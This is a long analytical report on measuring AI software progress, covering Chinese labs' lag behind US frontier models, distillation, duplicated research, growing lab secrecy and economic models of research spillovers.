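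DeepSeek's model transforms the query once and compares the result directly with every stored summary. Rotary encoding, which marks word order by rotating the keys, would prevent this because the rotation differs from word to word. DeepSeek therefore stores the position information in 64 separate numbers, which all 128 comparisons share. Together with the summary, this makes 576 numbers instead of 32,768, a 57-fold reduction.

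DeepSeek's report on V2 gives a smaller saving, 93.3%, because it compares the model with a predecessor that already stored less than standard attention. Part of that saving came from storing each number less precisely. V2 could generate text up to 5.76 times as fast as the predecessor, partly because of its other design changes. As with FlashAttention, a measure that counts training operations would show almost no gain from the method. The saving still matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates huge numbers of practice answers during training.

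Moonshot used DeepSeek-V2's memory-saving method, multi-head latent attention, in Kimi K2, but there is little sign that American frontier laboratories adopted it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their main models. The best clue suggests that OpenAI did not adopt it, since its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, more than a year after V2, use an older way of saving memory. Another DeepSeek method, GRPO, simplifies reinforcement learning by scoring each answer against other answers to the same question, which removes the need for a second network to predict scores. NVIDIA and the non-profit Ai2, which are American but not frontier laboratories, have used GRPO in open models.

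### How far Chinese models trail

From 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap then seemed to narrow, though not steadily. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that some analysts thought it could cut the gap to "weeks". Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, estimated three to five months. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed six months, with a minimum of four, and thought Moonshot was further behind in pretraining than in post-training.

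Raschka (2026) gives the most recent figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counting the days since a public proprietary model first reached the same score. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no open model had done better in the meantime.

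Public tests probably make models behind the frontier look closer to it than they are. In October Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models independently, rebuilt its main index so that 60% of it uses private questions or held-out answers. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader widened from 3 points to 12, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Kimi came first on one of the nine tests, a test of work in a computer terminal, but scored 37% against Claude's 68% on a set of hard academic questions. The index changed in other ways at the same time, so the private questions and held-out answers may not explain all of the wider gap. But *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, also finds a longer lag on private tests (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six).

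Cyber tests give mixed results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly less capable than the newest frontier models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported two months later that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, then five months old.

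All these lags compare released models, so they leave out models the leaders have finished but not released. They are also weak evidence of who has the better software, because Chinese laboratories have much less compute. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, the combined effect equals a 12-fold yearly rise in compute. A laboratory with equally good software and a tenth of the compute would then trail by ln 10 / ln 12 years, or about 11 months. If software efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, the lag would be about seven and a half months. Chinese models have trailed by about that much or less, so on public benchmarks their software looks roughly as efficient as the leaders', and perhaps more so.

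Individual models can reverse the expected ranking. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. Its speculative figure for Grok 4, which xAI released four months earlier, is about 120 times as high. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 and Grok 4 scored 147, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. A boundary based on capability alone would have admitted xAI in mid-2025 and excluded Moonshot, which apparently got far more capability out of each training operation. These figures can't show whether Moonshot invented its efficiency gains, copied them or took them from another company's model.

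### Whether scarcity makes followers inventive

Anson Ho doubts that followers will out-invent the leaders. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), he points out that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, so a follower can test fewer ideas, especially in runs large enough to show whether a method scales. Some methods also save more compute in larger runs, so they are worth more to the laboratories with the most compute. The leaders can also pay more for talent, with a junior research scientist earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

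Ho adds that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because those companies had unusually many good researchers as well as unusually many chips, and the original Transformer experiments needed only eight chips.

He also gives the case that scarcity can encourage new designs. A laboratory short of compute has to find ways to use less of it, and may try an unproven design. A frontier laboratory whose training run costs many times as much would lose more if such a design failed, so it may keep to methods that work.

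Kimi K3 is the best recent example for that side. Moonshot changed how information moves along the text and between layers, and made the network sparser, so that it uses only 16 of its 896 expert subnetworks at a time. Moonshot estimates that these changes, together with better data and training recipes, produced a total gain of about 2.5-fold over Kimi K2, released a year earlier. That rate is respectable but slightly below the older estimate of threefold a year for the whole field, so it hardly shows that scarcity makes researchers unusually inventive.

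Credit for K3's attention method is also hard to assign. The method resembles Gated DeltaNet, a design from late 2024 that Lambert says owed much to academics. Ai2, Alibaba and NVIDIA have used related designs. Moonshot improved the idea and made it work in a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, much as it had done with Muon.

Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories get more from their money than American ones, partly for reasons unrelated to invention. He says they have had fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their compute for training, and that catching up costs less than finding the next big step.

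Ho's argument is mostly about whether followers can overtake leaders, but followers don't have to overtake leaders to count in the input series. A laboratory that produces one useful idea for every ten of OpenAI's contributes something if OpenAI can use it. Ho notes that leaders can copy followers too, especially those that release their models openly. If so, Chinese laboratories should get a spillover weight above zero even if they never lead.

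### Distillation

A follower can also learn directly from the leader's model. In the original form of distillation, a small model trains on the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next word. A follower that pays for access usually sees only the finished text, but it can still send the teacher many questions, keep the good answers and train its own model to produce similar ones.

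Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance using 3% of the teacher's training compute. DeepSeek later distilled its R1 reasoning model into smaller Qwen models from Alibaba, using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The table gives some of the results that Epoch AI reports. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

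| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of the teacher's score on MATH but lost about a third of it on the other two tests. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but by less than the tenfold needed to close the gap.

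Distillation transfers a model's answers but not the method for training it, so a laboratory that distills doesn't learn how to build the next model. It still needs its own reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning across many kinds of task. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts, and leading laboratories can keep their best models private.

For the same reason, a distilled model's low training compute is poor evidence of original research. The 3% figure for DistilBERT excludes the compute used to train its teacher. Suppose a follower matches a frontier model with a tenth of the compute, and distillation accounts for a factor of five of that reduction. The follower's own methods and those it copied from papers then account for the remaining factor of two, or 30% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. An AI Futures Model co-author found that including distilled models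 also raises estimates of software progress.

American companies and officials think distillation explains a good deal of Chinese progress. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million of these exchanges, according to VentureBeat, and targeted coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, among other skills. In July the US government accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model to develop K3, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). In September a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy.

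The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own architecture. Lambert agrees that distillation contributed relatively little at most. Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled". 佘 also argues that K3.1 Pro improved after American laboratories had tightened their defences, which would be odd if Chinese models depended entirely on copying.

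That last argument has a weakness. Franzen (2026) explains in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro is K3 with further post-training. Copied answers help most at that stage. Moonshot could also have used answers it had collected earlier.

The accusers' figures don't settle the matter either, because they measure how much Chinese companies took, not how much it helped. If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, the figure Ho uses for MiniMax, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges come to 34 billion tokens, more than eight times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. That is enough to matter, but only Moonshot could find out whether it did, by training K3 again without those answers.

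Distillation transfers knowledge from the leader to the follower, so however much it helped Moonshot, it is no reason to count Moonshot's staff in the input series as contributors to frontier progress.

### Duplicated research

A laboratory behind the frontier may spend much of its time working out what the leader already knows, even if it never copies the leader's answers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which one frontier laboratory takes the lead with an advance, then loses it as others work out what it did. By the paper's measure, open models have caught up about twice as fast in each new era as in the one before. Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5, an early agentic model, in 4.8 months.

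AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew its general design but not the details, and built a rival called RoseTTAFold within seven months. RoseTTAFold's accuracy score was about 80%, against AlphaFold 2's 90%. DeepMind published the missing details on the same day that the academics published their program. The academics did real research that took skill, but this is an unusually clear case in which much of the work solved problems that another lab had already solved.

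If duplication takes up a constant share of followers' time, it doesn't affect the growth rate of their useful input, though a broad count will give them too much weight. A changing share does affect growth. Suppose follower staff double from 1,000 to 2,000 in a year, while the share of their work that is new falls from 40% to 30%. Useful input then rises only from 400 to 600. A headcount would show 2-fold growth instead of 1.5-fold, and the estimate of r would be too low.

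The exponent λ in the Jones equation already allows for researchers who repeat each other's work, so an estimator who also removes duplicated effort from the input should use a λ closer to 1 to avoid correcting for duplication twice. Narrow counts contain duplication too, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep many methods secret from each other and presumably pay several teams to discover the same things.

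Nobody has measured how much of the research at follower labs duplicates earlier work. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which shows that they still need to do research even though they can copy others. Some of those experiments must reproduce known results and some must test new ideas, but the spending figures don't separate the two.

### Companies that publish, make chips or sell data

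Some large companies publish useful methods without having a leading model. Microsoft and Meta supplied a quarter of the methods in Barnett's catalogue. A strict definition of the frontier can also be awkward because model rankings change quickly. When Lambert ranked laboratories by their best models in July 2026, Google DeepMind came seventh, behind Moonshot and Zhipu. By October its Gemini 4 Argon was ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index. A series of researcher counts based on such rankings would have excluded the whole staff of the company that developed the Transformer, then restored them a few months later.

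Chip makers improve AI software because it helps them sell chips. NVIDIA writes much of the code that customers use for training. It also publishes open models, the Nemotron family. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* describes these models as a bet that customisable AI will increase demand for NVIDIA's products. Customers can use this work without rediscovering anything, so it probably deserves a higher weight than most outside research. But most of it helps chips run faster. If the estimator already measures experiment compute by what the chips achieve in practice, the compute series includes this benefit, and adding the engineers who produced it would count it twice.

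Data suppliers are probably the most important omission. They employ people to write and grade examples, and increasingly build reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. An environment might contain a broken program and tests that show whether the model has repaired it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related work. Surge AI's revenue alone exceeds what OpenAI paid in salaries in 2024.

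In Patel and Han's experiments on public text, data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined logarithmic gain from data and model recipes. Leaving these firms out therefore does more harm than it would if clever algorithms drove nearly all software progress. An estimate of r is inconsistent if its output includes gains from data but its input excludes the people who made the data.

Suppliers don't fit the usual case for a spillover weight, because the laboratories pay them. Their work is closer to contracted research. An input series based on a laboratory's total research spending would include it, but a headcount would not. Counting every contractor as a researcher would also be wrong, since someone who grades a hundred answers a day does a different job from the person who decides what a model should learn from them. Spending is the better measure, although a data set sold to five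 laboratories should be counted only once in a total for the whole sector.

Including suppliers could lower r, unlike adding academics, a group that grows slowly. In an invented example, a laboratory starts by spending equal amounts on research staff and outside data. Over a year, staff spending grows 2.3-fold and data spending grows fourfold, so total spending grows 3.15-fold. If software progress is threefold, r falls from 1.3 for staff alone to 0.96 for staff and data together.

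Chinese laboratories use some of the same suppliers. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American firms help supply training data for Chinese models. China has its own data industry, but Lambert describes it as far behind Anthropic's billion-dollar budgets. If data matters as much as Ho believes, that difference in spending could hold Chinese laboratories back even where their algorithms are as good as anyone's.

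## Secrecy since 2020 and how ideas still travel

When Google published the Transformer in 2017, researchers anywhere could read how it worked and try to improve it. Most useful results were available to everyone, so someone counting contributors could reasonably treat AI research as one effort. Since about 2023, the leading laboratories have published much less. Their staff can still read outside work, but rivals and other outsiders see less of theirs, so each laboratory's progress now draws on a somewhat different set of researchers.

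### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI's papers on two of its models show the change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3 in enough detail for another well-funded laboratory to try to reproduce it. The paper gave the dimensions, learning rates and batch sizes of eight models and explained how the team had filtered 45 terabytes of web text down to 570 gigabytes. It also reported that a bug had left some test material in the training data and that retraining would have cost too much.

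Three years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out almost all such information, citing competition and safety.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Design | 96 layers, each with 96 attention heads | "Transformer-style" |
| Training text | 300 billion tokens, with the share from each of five sources | Public and licensed data, amounts withheld |
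| Training compute | About 3 × 10^23 operations | Withheld |
| Hardware | NVIDIA V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld |

The GPT-4 report does contain one technical result. OpenAI trained small models, fitted a curve to their errors and used it to predict GPT-4's error:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the error in predicting OpenAI's own code, C is training compute, and c is the error that no amount of compute would remove. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was accurate. But OpenAI didn't publish a, b or c, and its chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Rivals learned that OpenAI had made very large training runs predictable, but not how it had done so.

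### Publication since 2023

Google DeepMind used to publish a great deal. It produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, more than Microsoft or Stanford, according to figures from the research firm Zeta Alpha in Sifted. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had made publishing harder. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) mentions stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* adds that DeepMind held back "strategic" papers for six months. It quotes one current researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

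DeepMind also blocked some papers outright, including some with sensitive information about its Gemini models and others with comparisons that made Gemini look bad, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Suppressing an unflattering comparison doesn't hide a method, but it may hide which method works better. All these accounts draw on the same newspaper story and its anonymous sources, so they are better evidence that the rules changed than of how many papers were withheld.

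*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader measure, scoring companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, not far above the 2023 average of 37. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and how people use their models.

The fall in the average exaggerates the change, because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But four companies scored in both years also fell, Meta by 29 points, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6 and Anthropic by 5. AI21 Labs disclosed the compute for its main model in 2024 but not in 2025, a change that doesn't depend on the scoring rules. The index is also a crude guide to disclosure about software progress, because only three of its indicators directly concern training methods, and a company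 could gain points by describing its privacy policy.

The newest reports point towards more secrecy. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That debate is mainly about safety, but keeping a model internal would also deprive rivals of clues about how it works.

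### Weights and methods

OpenAI published GPT-3's methods but not its weights. A developer can also release a model's weights while withholding most of its methods. Anyone with the weights can run the model, train it further and see its design, including the number of layers and the kind of attention. That is how outsiders know that OpenAI's gpt-oss models use an older way of saving memory. But the weights don't show which text the developer chose for training, how it set the learning rate or which experiments failed.

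Companies that release weights can therefore still be secretive. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 points in the transparency index, below the average for all companies, whereas IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged 81. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. This is a large omission because better data may account for much of software progress.

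Even so, DeepSeek's reports explain its designs in enough detail that Barnett could catalogue 17 methods in one model. For an input series, published methods matter more than published weights, because other researchers can use the methods in their next models. Weights mostly help people use or adapt the model already released.

### From one pool of knowledge to several

Suppose the research world consists of laboratories A, B and C, plus outsiders. The diagram shows how knowledge moves among them when everyone publishes and when the laboratories publish selectively.

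```
EVERYONE PUBLISHES
A, B, C and outsiders  ->  public pool  ->  everyone

LABORATORIES PUBLISH SELECTIVELY
outsiders, plus a little from A, B and C  ->  public pool  ->  everyone
most of A's work  ->  A only
most of B's work  ->  B only
most of C's work  ->  C only
```

In the second case, each lab draws on the public pool of ideas and its own private one. The private pools overlap because labs facing the same problems often find the same answers.

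In an invented example, three laboratories and a group of outsiders each do enough research to make ten findings a year. At first everyone publishes everything, and no two groups make the same finding. Later each laboratory publishes two of its ten findings and keeps eight secret. Four of those eight are findings that both other laboratories have also made and kept secret.

| | Everyone publishes | Laboratories publish two in ten |
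|---|---|---|
| Findings outsiders can use | 40 | 16 |
| Findings each laboratory can use | 40 | 24 |
| Different findings in the whole field | 40 | 32 |

Everyone works as hard as before, and a headcount would be the same in both columns. But the field makes a fifth fewer distinct findings because the laboratories repeat each other's work. Secrecy hurts the outsiders more than the laboratories, since each laboratory still has its own results and all ten of the outsiders' findings.

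The effect on r depends on whether secrecy is still increasing. If the laboratories moved from the first column to the second over five years, while every group's research effort grew 2.3-fold a year, the findings available to each laboratory would grow only about 2.1-fold a year. If software efficiency tripled each year, r would be 1.5 rather than the 1.3 calculated from headcount. Once secrecy stopped increasing, the available findings would again grow as fast as research effort.

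The example assumes that outside research remains as useful as it was. Laboratories still read the academic literature, which Epoch AI cites as a sign that knowledge spills over in both directions. But outsiders who can't see the current training recipe may work on improving an old one. For example, an academic who beats AdamW by 10% does not help a laboratory that replaced AdamW two years ago. Publications from DeepSeek and Moonshot reduce this problem by giving outsiders a fairly recent recipe to work on. The problem would get worse if those companies also stopped publishing.

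### Staff, talk and public hints

Ideas still leave secretive laboratories when researchers change jobs, when they talk to friends elsewhere, and when outsiders reconstruct a method from public information.

Staff moves probably transfer the most knowledge per person. A researcher who leaves can't take the code but will remember which experiments failed, and papers rarely report those failures. Six of the 31 people who wrote the GPT-3 paper, including the first two named, were among the founders of Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI had published a good deal about GPT-3 by then, but the founders also knew what the paper had left out. People move from richer laboratories to poorer ones and the other way. Epoch AI gives the examples of moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral and from universities into industry. A count of such moves would be a useful measure of spillovers if it distinguished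 senior researchers who had seen the whole recipe from new graduates who had worked on one part.

Informal talk is harder to measure. Anson Ho of Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced OpenAI's o1 reasoning model within about two weeks of its announcement. If true, this is the fastest known case of one frontier laboratory reproducing another's model. But the claim is gossip, so it is more useful as an example of informal talk than as a measurement of it.

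Reconstruction from public hints can produce large errors. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (March 2023) tried to work out GPT-4's size from the scaling curve in OpenAI's report. It estimated about 28 trillion tokens of training text if GPT-4 followed the published scaling rules for ordinary models, but a "more realistic" 2 trillion if it used mixture-of-experts, a 14-fold difference that depended on one undisclosed design choice.

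Public models give other clues. Ho infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. The most useful clue may be that an approach works, because a rival that knows this can put many more people on it, even without any details. Ho calls this a "four-minute mile" effect, after the barrier that Roger Bannister broke in 1954 and another runner broke within weeks. When a laboratory keeps its best model internal, rivals don't get this clue either.

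### How fast rivals caught up

AlphaFold 2 and o1 are useful cases because the dates are clear and the leader initially kept the details back.

| Advance | Follower | Time after announcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold, by academics | About 7 months | 80% accuracy against 90% |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Anthropic, internally | About 2 weeks, by hearsay | Unknown |
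| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | About 4 months | 12 points behind |
| o1-preview | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months | Closed the original gap |
| GPT-5.2 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | 6 months | Ahead |

The DeepSeek and Zhipu results come from Cloutier and colleagues, who scored models on a different set of benchmarks for each period.

The academics who built RoseTTAFold knew that AlphaFold 2 worked directly from the aligned sequences of related proteins, that it used attention, and that its final stage handled a molecule consistently however it was rotated. They didn't know the exact architecture, the loss function, or the training tricks. Epoch AI estimates that they trained RoseTTAFold with 1.4 × 10^21 operations, about half as many as DeepMind used for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold was also less accurate, so the lower compute doesn't show that they had found a more efficient method.

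A small team came close without the details, so general hints can help a lot. But reproducing a frontier language model today would probably be harder for outsiders than this case suggests. Both teams could train on public protein databases, whereas laboratories now buy or generate much of their data. Training RoseTTAFold also took only four weeks on 64 chips, which an academic team could afford, but no university could pay for a current frontier training run.

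A laboratory can keep a method secret only until a rival reproduces and publishes it, as happened with reasoning models. Several laboratories had their own within months of OpenAI releasing o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 operations, and makes a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1. DeepSeek published its method, so outsiders learned how to train a reasoning model from DeepSeek rather than OpenAI.

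The rivals may already have had something to build on, though. Cloutier and colleagues say that every major laboratory was publishing research on using more compute to answer questions by mid-2024, before o1 appeared. OpenAI had also hinted at its approach by publishing a paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and by hiring Noam Brown, who is known for programs that play poker. Some rivals would probably have built reasoning models anyway, perhaps a few months later, and for them the spillover from OpenAI is only the time they saved.

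Announcement dates also understate the leader's advantage. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model, and o1 must also have existed for some time before its announcement in September 2024. If OpenAI had o1 four months before announcing it, the updated R1 took about a year to catch up, rather than 8.5 months.

Fast catch-up is still hard to reconcile with the claim that secrecy has stopped ideas from spreading. Mozilla and Epoch AI both put the average gap between open and closed models at about four months. But the length of the gap doesn't show how much rivals spend to close it. If a rival needs four months and a billion dollars of experiments to rediscover a method that it could once have read in a paper, the method has spread quickly, but the original research has saved the rival very little work. Distillation also narrows the gap in scores without transferring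 the method.

### Compute and secret methods in 809 models

Another way to judge how much secrecy matters is to ask whether some developers get more from the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted an equation of this form:

ln[y/(1 − y)] = constant + k log₁₀C + p + d + e

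Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, corrected for guessing. C is training compute. The term p is the same for every model from a given period and represents progress that all developers share. The term d is the same for every model from a given developer, and e is whatever remains.

The fitted value of k is 0.789. An advantage of size d is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

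M = 10^(d/0.789)

For shared progress between the first and last periods, the advantage is 0.692, which gives an M of 7.5. The midpoints of those periods are roughly 1.6 years apart, so that would be about 3.5-fold a year, close to the older estimate for the whole field.

Across all the models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores and developers explained 14%. The equation left 47% unexplained. The paper's abstract attributes 80 to 90% of performance differences at the frontier to compute, but that figure comes from a separate calculation. Mertens and colleagues took the top-scoring models from the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and divided each model's score into the parts of the equation. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

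Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between those two models. On the equation's scale, this raised the score by 2.9, while shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between OpenAI and Meta added 0.3. GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size, which reduced the gain by 1.3. The study is good evidence that a laboratory short of compute would struggle to build the best model by clever methods alone.

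It is much weaker evidence that secret methods are unimportant. A method that made training ten times as efficient would add 0.79 to the score, which is small next to 2.9, but a tenfold gain in efficiency is very large for an estimate of r. Secret research could explain much of the improvement in software even if compute explains most of the improvement in models.

The estimates are also least reliable for the most secretive developers. OpenAI's advantage over small developers is estimated at about tenfold in compute, but the standard error is so large that the data are consistent with anything from a fifth to about 550-fold. The advantages of Anthropic and xAI are just as uncertain. These companies don't disclose the size of their models, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from LifeArchitect.ai. When they left those estimates out, DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4.5 as the last model, and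 compute still contributed the most.

"Secret sauce" is a misleading name for the developer term, which includes good data, skilled engineering and stronger models used as teachers, whether or not the developer keeps them secret. Microsoft and NVIDIA have the largest advantages, about 60-fold each, and both publish a lot. The term is also fixed over time for each developer, so a secret discovery that improved only OpenAI's later models would go into the unexplained part. If a method works better at larger scale, as the Transformer does, some of its benefit may be counted as an effect of compute.

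Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data didn't cover the compute such models use while answering. Their main results therefore leave out the methods behind reasoning models, the best-known secret of the period. With those models included, frontier progress depended less on compute, although compute was still the largest factor.

All the shared progress measured in the regression came between the first period and the second, which began in late 2023. This would be expected if laboratories had stopped sharing their methods, but the standard errors are consistent with a good deal of further progress. Many of the 809 models are also adapted from older ones. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 211 base models account for 770 of the models. New releases built on old base models would make shared progress look slower than it was.

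### Counting papers after laboratories stop publishing

Counting papers made sense when laboratories published most of their important work. A count of the most-cited papers in 2022 would have included much of DeepMind's research, but a count today would miss more of it because DeepMind now publishes only what its managers approve.

Delaying papers distorts a laboratory's paper count temporarily, but papers that managers block never appear in it. Suppose a laboratory's output of papers has been growing 50% a year, and it starts holding every paper back for six months. Its count falls by a third in the first year, rises 2.7-fold in the second and then returns to growing 50% a year. A growth estimate based only on the first two years would be meaningless. If managers instead block papers, and the share published falls from 80% to 40% while the laboratory's research doubles, its count doesn't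 change.

Paper-based series that continue past 2023 therefore probably understate the growth of research at frontier laboratories and inflate estimates of r. Staff counts avoid this problem because outsiders can estimate them even for companies that publish almost nothing. A researcher could use staff counts for the laboratories and paper counts for everyone else, after removing papers by laboratory employees. But switching from papers to staff partway through a series would create a jump in the data unrelated to research.

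Staff numbers also don't determine which laboratories to include. In 2018 one list of authors could work reasonably well for Google, OpenAI and a university, because all three could read most of the same work. In 2026 a series for OpenAI should count OpenAI's own researchers in full and Anthropic's only to the extent that their ideas reach OpenAI, and a series for Anthropic should do the reverse.

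## Weighting outside research by its spillovers

An input series for OpenAI that partly counts Anthropic's researchers requires an estimate of how much of their work OpenAI can use. Innovation economists have faced the same problem with ordinary companies since the 1970s. A drug company learns a lot from other drug companies and a little from chemical firms, so it draws on more than its own research but much less than all industrial research. Economists therefore multiply each outside firm's research by a spillover weight, then add up the results.

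### Research stocks and borrowed knowledge

Griliches (1979), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, treated research as a kind of capital that a firm builds up over time and that gradually loses its value. In the simplest version, a firm's research stock K follows

K(t) = (1 − δ) K(t − 1) + R(t)

R(t) is the research done in year t, and δ (delta) is the share of the old stock that loses its value each year. If δ is 0.15, a firm that starts the year with a stock of 100 and does 30 units of new research ends it with a stock of 115.

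Griliches allowed for more complicated timing, since research can take years to affect a firm's results. He expected the effect of commercial research on the firm that paid for it to peak after three to five years, and little of the benefit to remain private after ten. A δ of 0.15 would leave a fifth of the original value after ten years, and 0.3 would leave 3%.

Part of this loss happens because better products replace old ones, and part because rivals learn what the firm knows. When rivals learn a method, its inventor loses an advantage, but the method works as well as before. Griliches therefore expected research to lose its value more slowly for society than for the firm. He also pointed out that spending can overstate new knowledge. If a firm can develop a product 10% better than an existing one for half the original development cost, it may well do so, because it would take over most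 of the original inventor's profits. Total research spending would then be 50% higher, but knowledge would have grown by only 10%.

To include outside research, he gave each firm or industry i a pool of borrowed knowledge:

P_i = sum over all others j of w_ij K_j

Here w_ij is the fraction of j's knowledge that i effectively borrows. It should shrink as the two become less alike in their technology.

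Griliches distinguished borrowing ideas from buying better products for the same price. A bank that buys a much better computer at the old price benefits from the computer maker's research, but its own researchers haven't learned anything. Makers of photographic equipment and scientific instruments may learn a lot from each other while trading little, because they work on similar problems. The pool should therefore include the idea a laboratory borrows when it reads the FlashAttention paper, but not the experiment compute it gains by buying faster chips from NVIDIA.

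His model also explains why returns to research look larger for an industry than for a firm. Suppose a firm's output is proportional to K^a × P^b, where K is the firm's own research stock and P is the industry's total stock. If one small firm raises its stock by 1%, its output rises by about *a*%. If every firm does so, each firm's output rises by about (*a* + *b*)%. The additional *b*% comes from spillovers, which an industry-wide estimate includes and a single-firm estimate mostly leaves out.

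### Technological closeness

Jaffe (1986), in *Technological Opportunity and Spillovers of R&D*, based the weights on patents. For each firm, list the share of its patents that falls in each technical field, and call the shares T. The weight between firms i and j is

w_ij = (sum of T_i × T_j over all fields) / √(sum of T_i² × sum of T_j²)

This is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 if the firms divide their patents among fields in the same proportions and 0 if they have no field in common. The shares below are invented.

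| Field | Frontier laboratory | Language group | Vision group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Image recognition | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Training software and hardware | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning | 20% | 10% | 0% |

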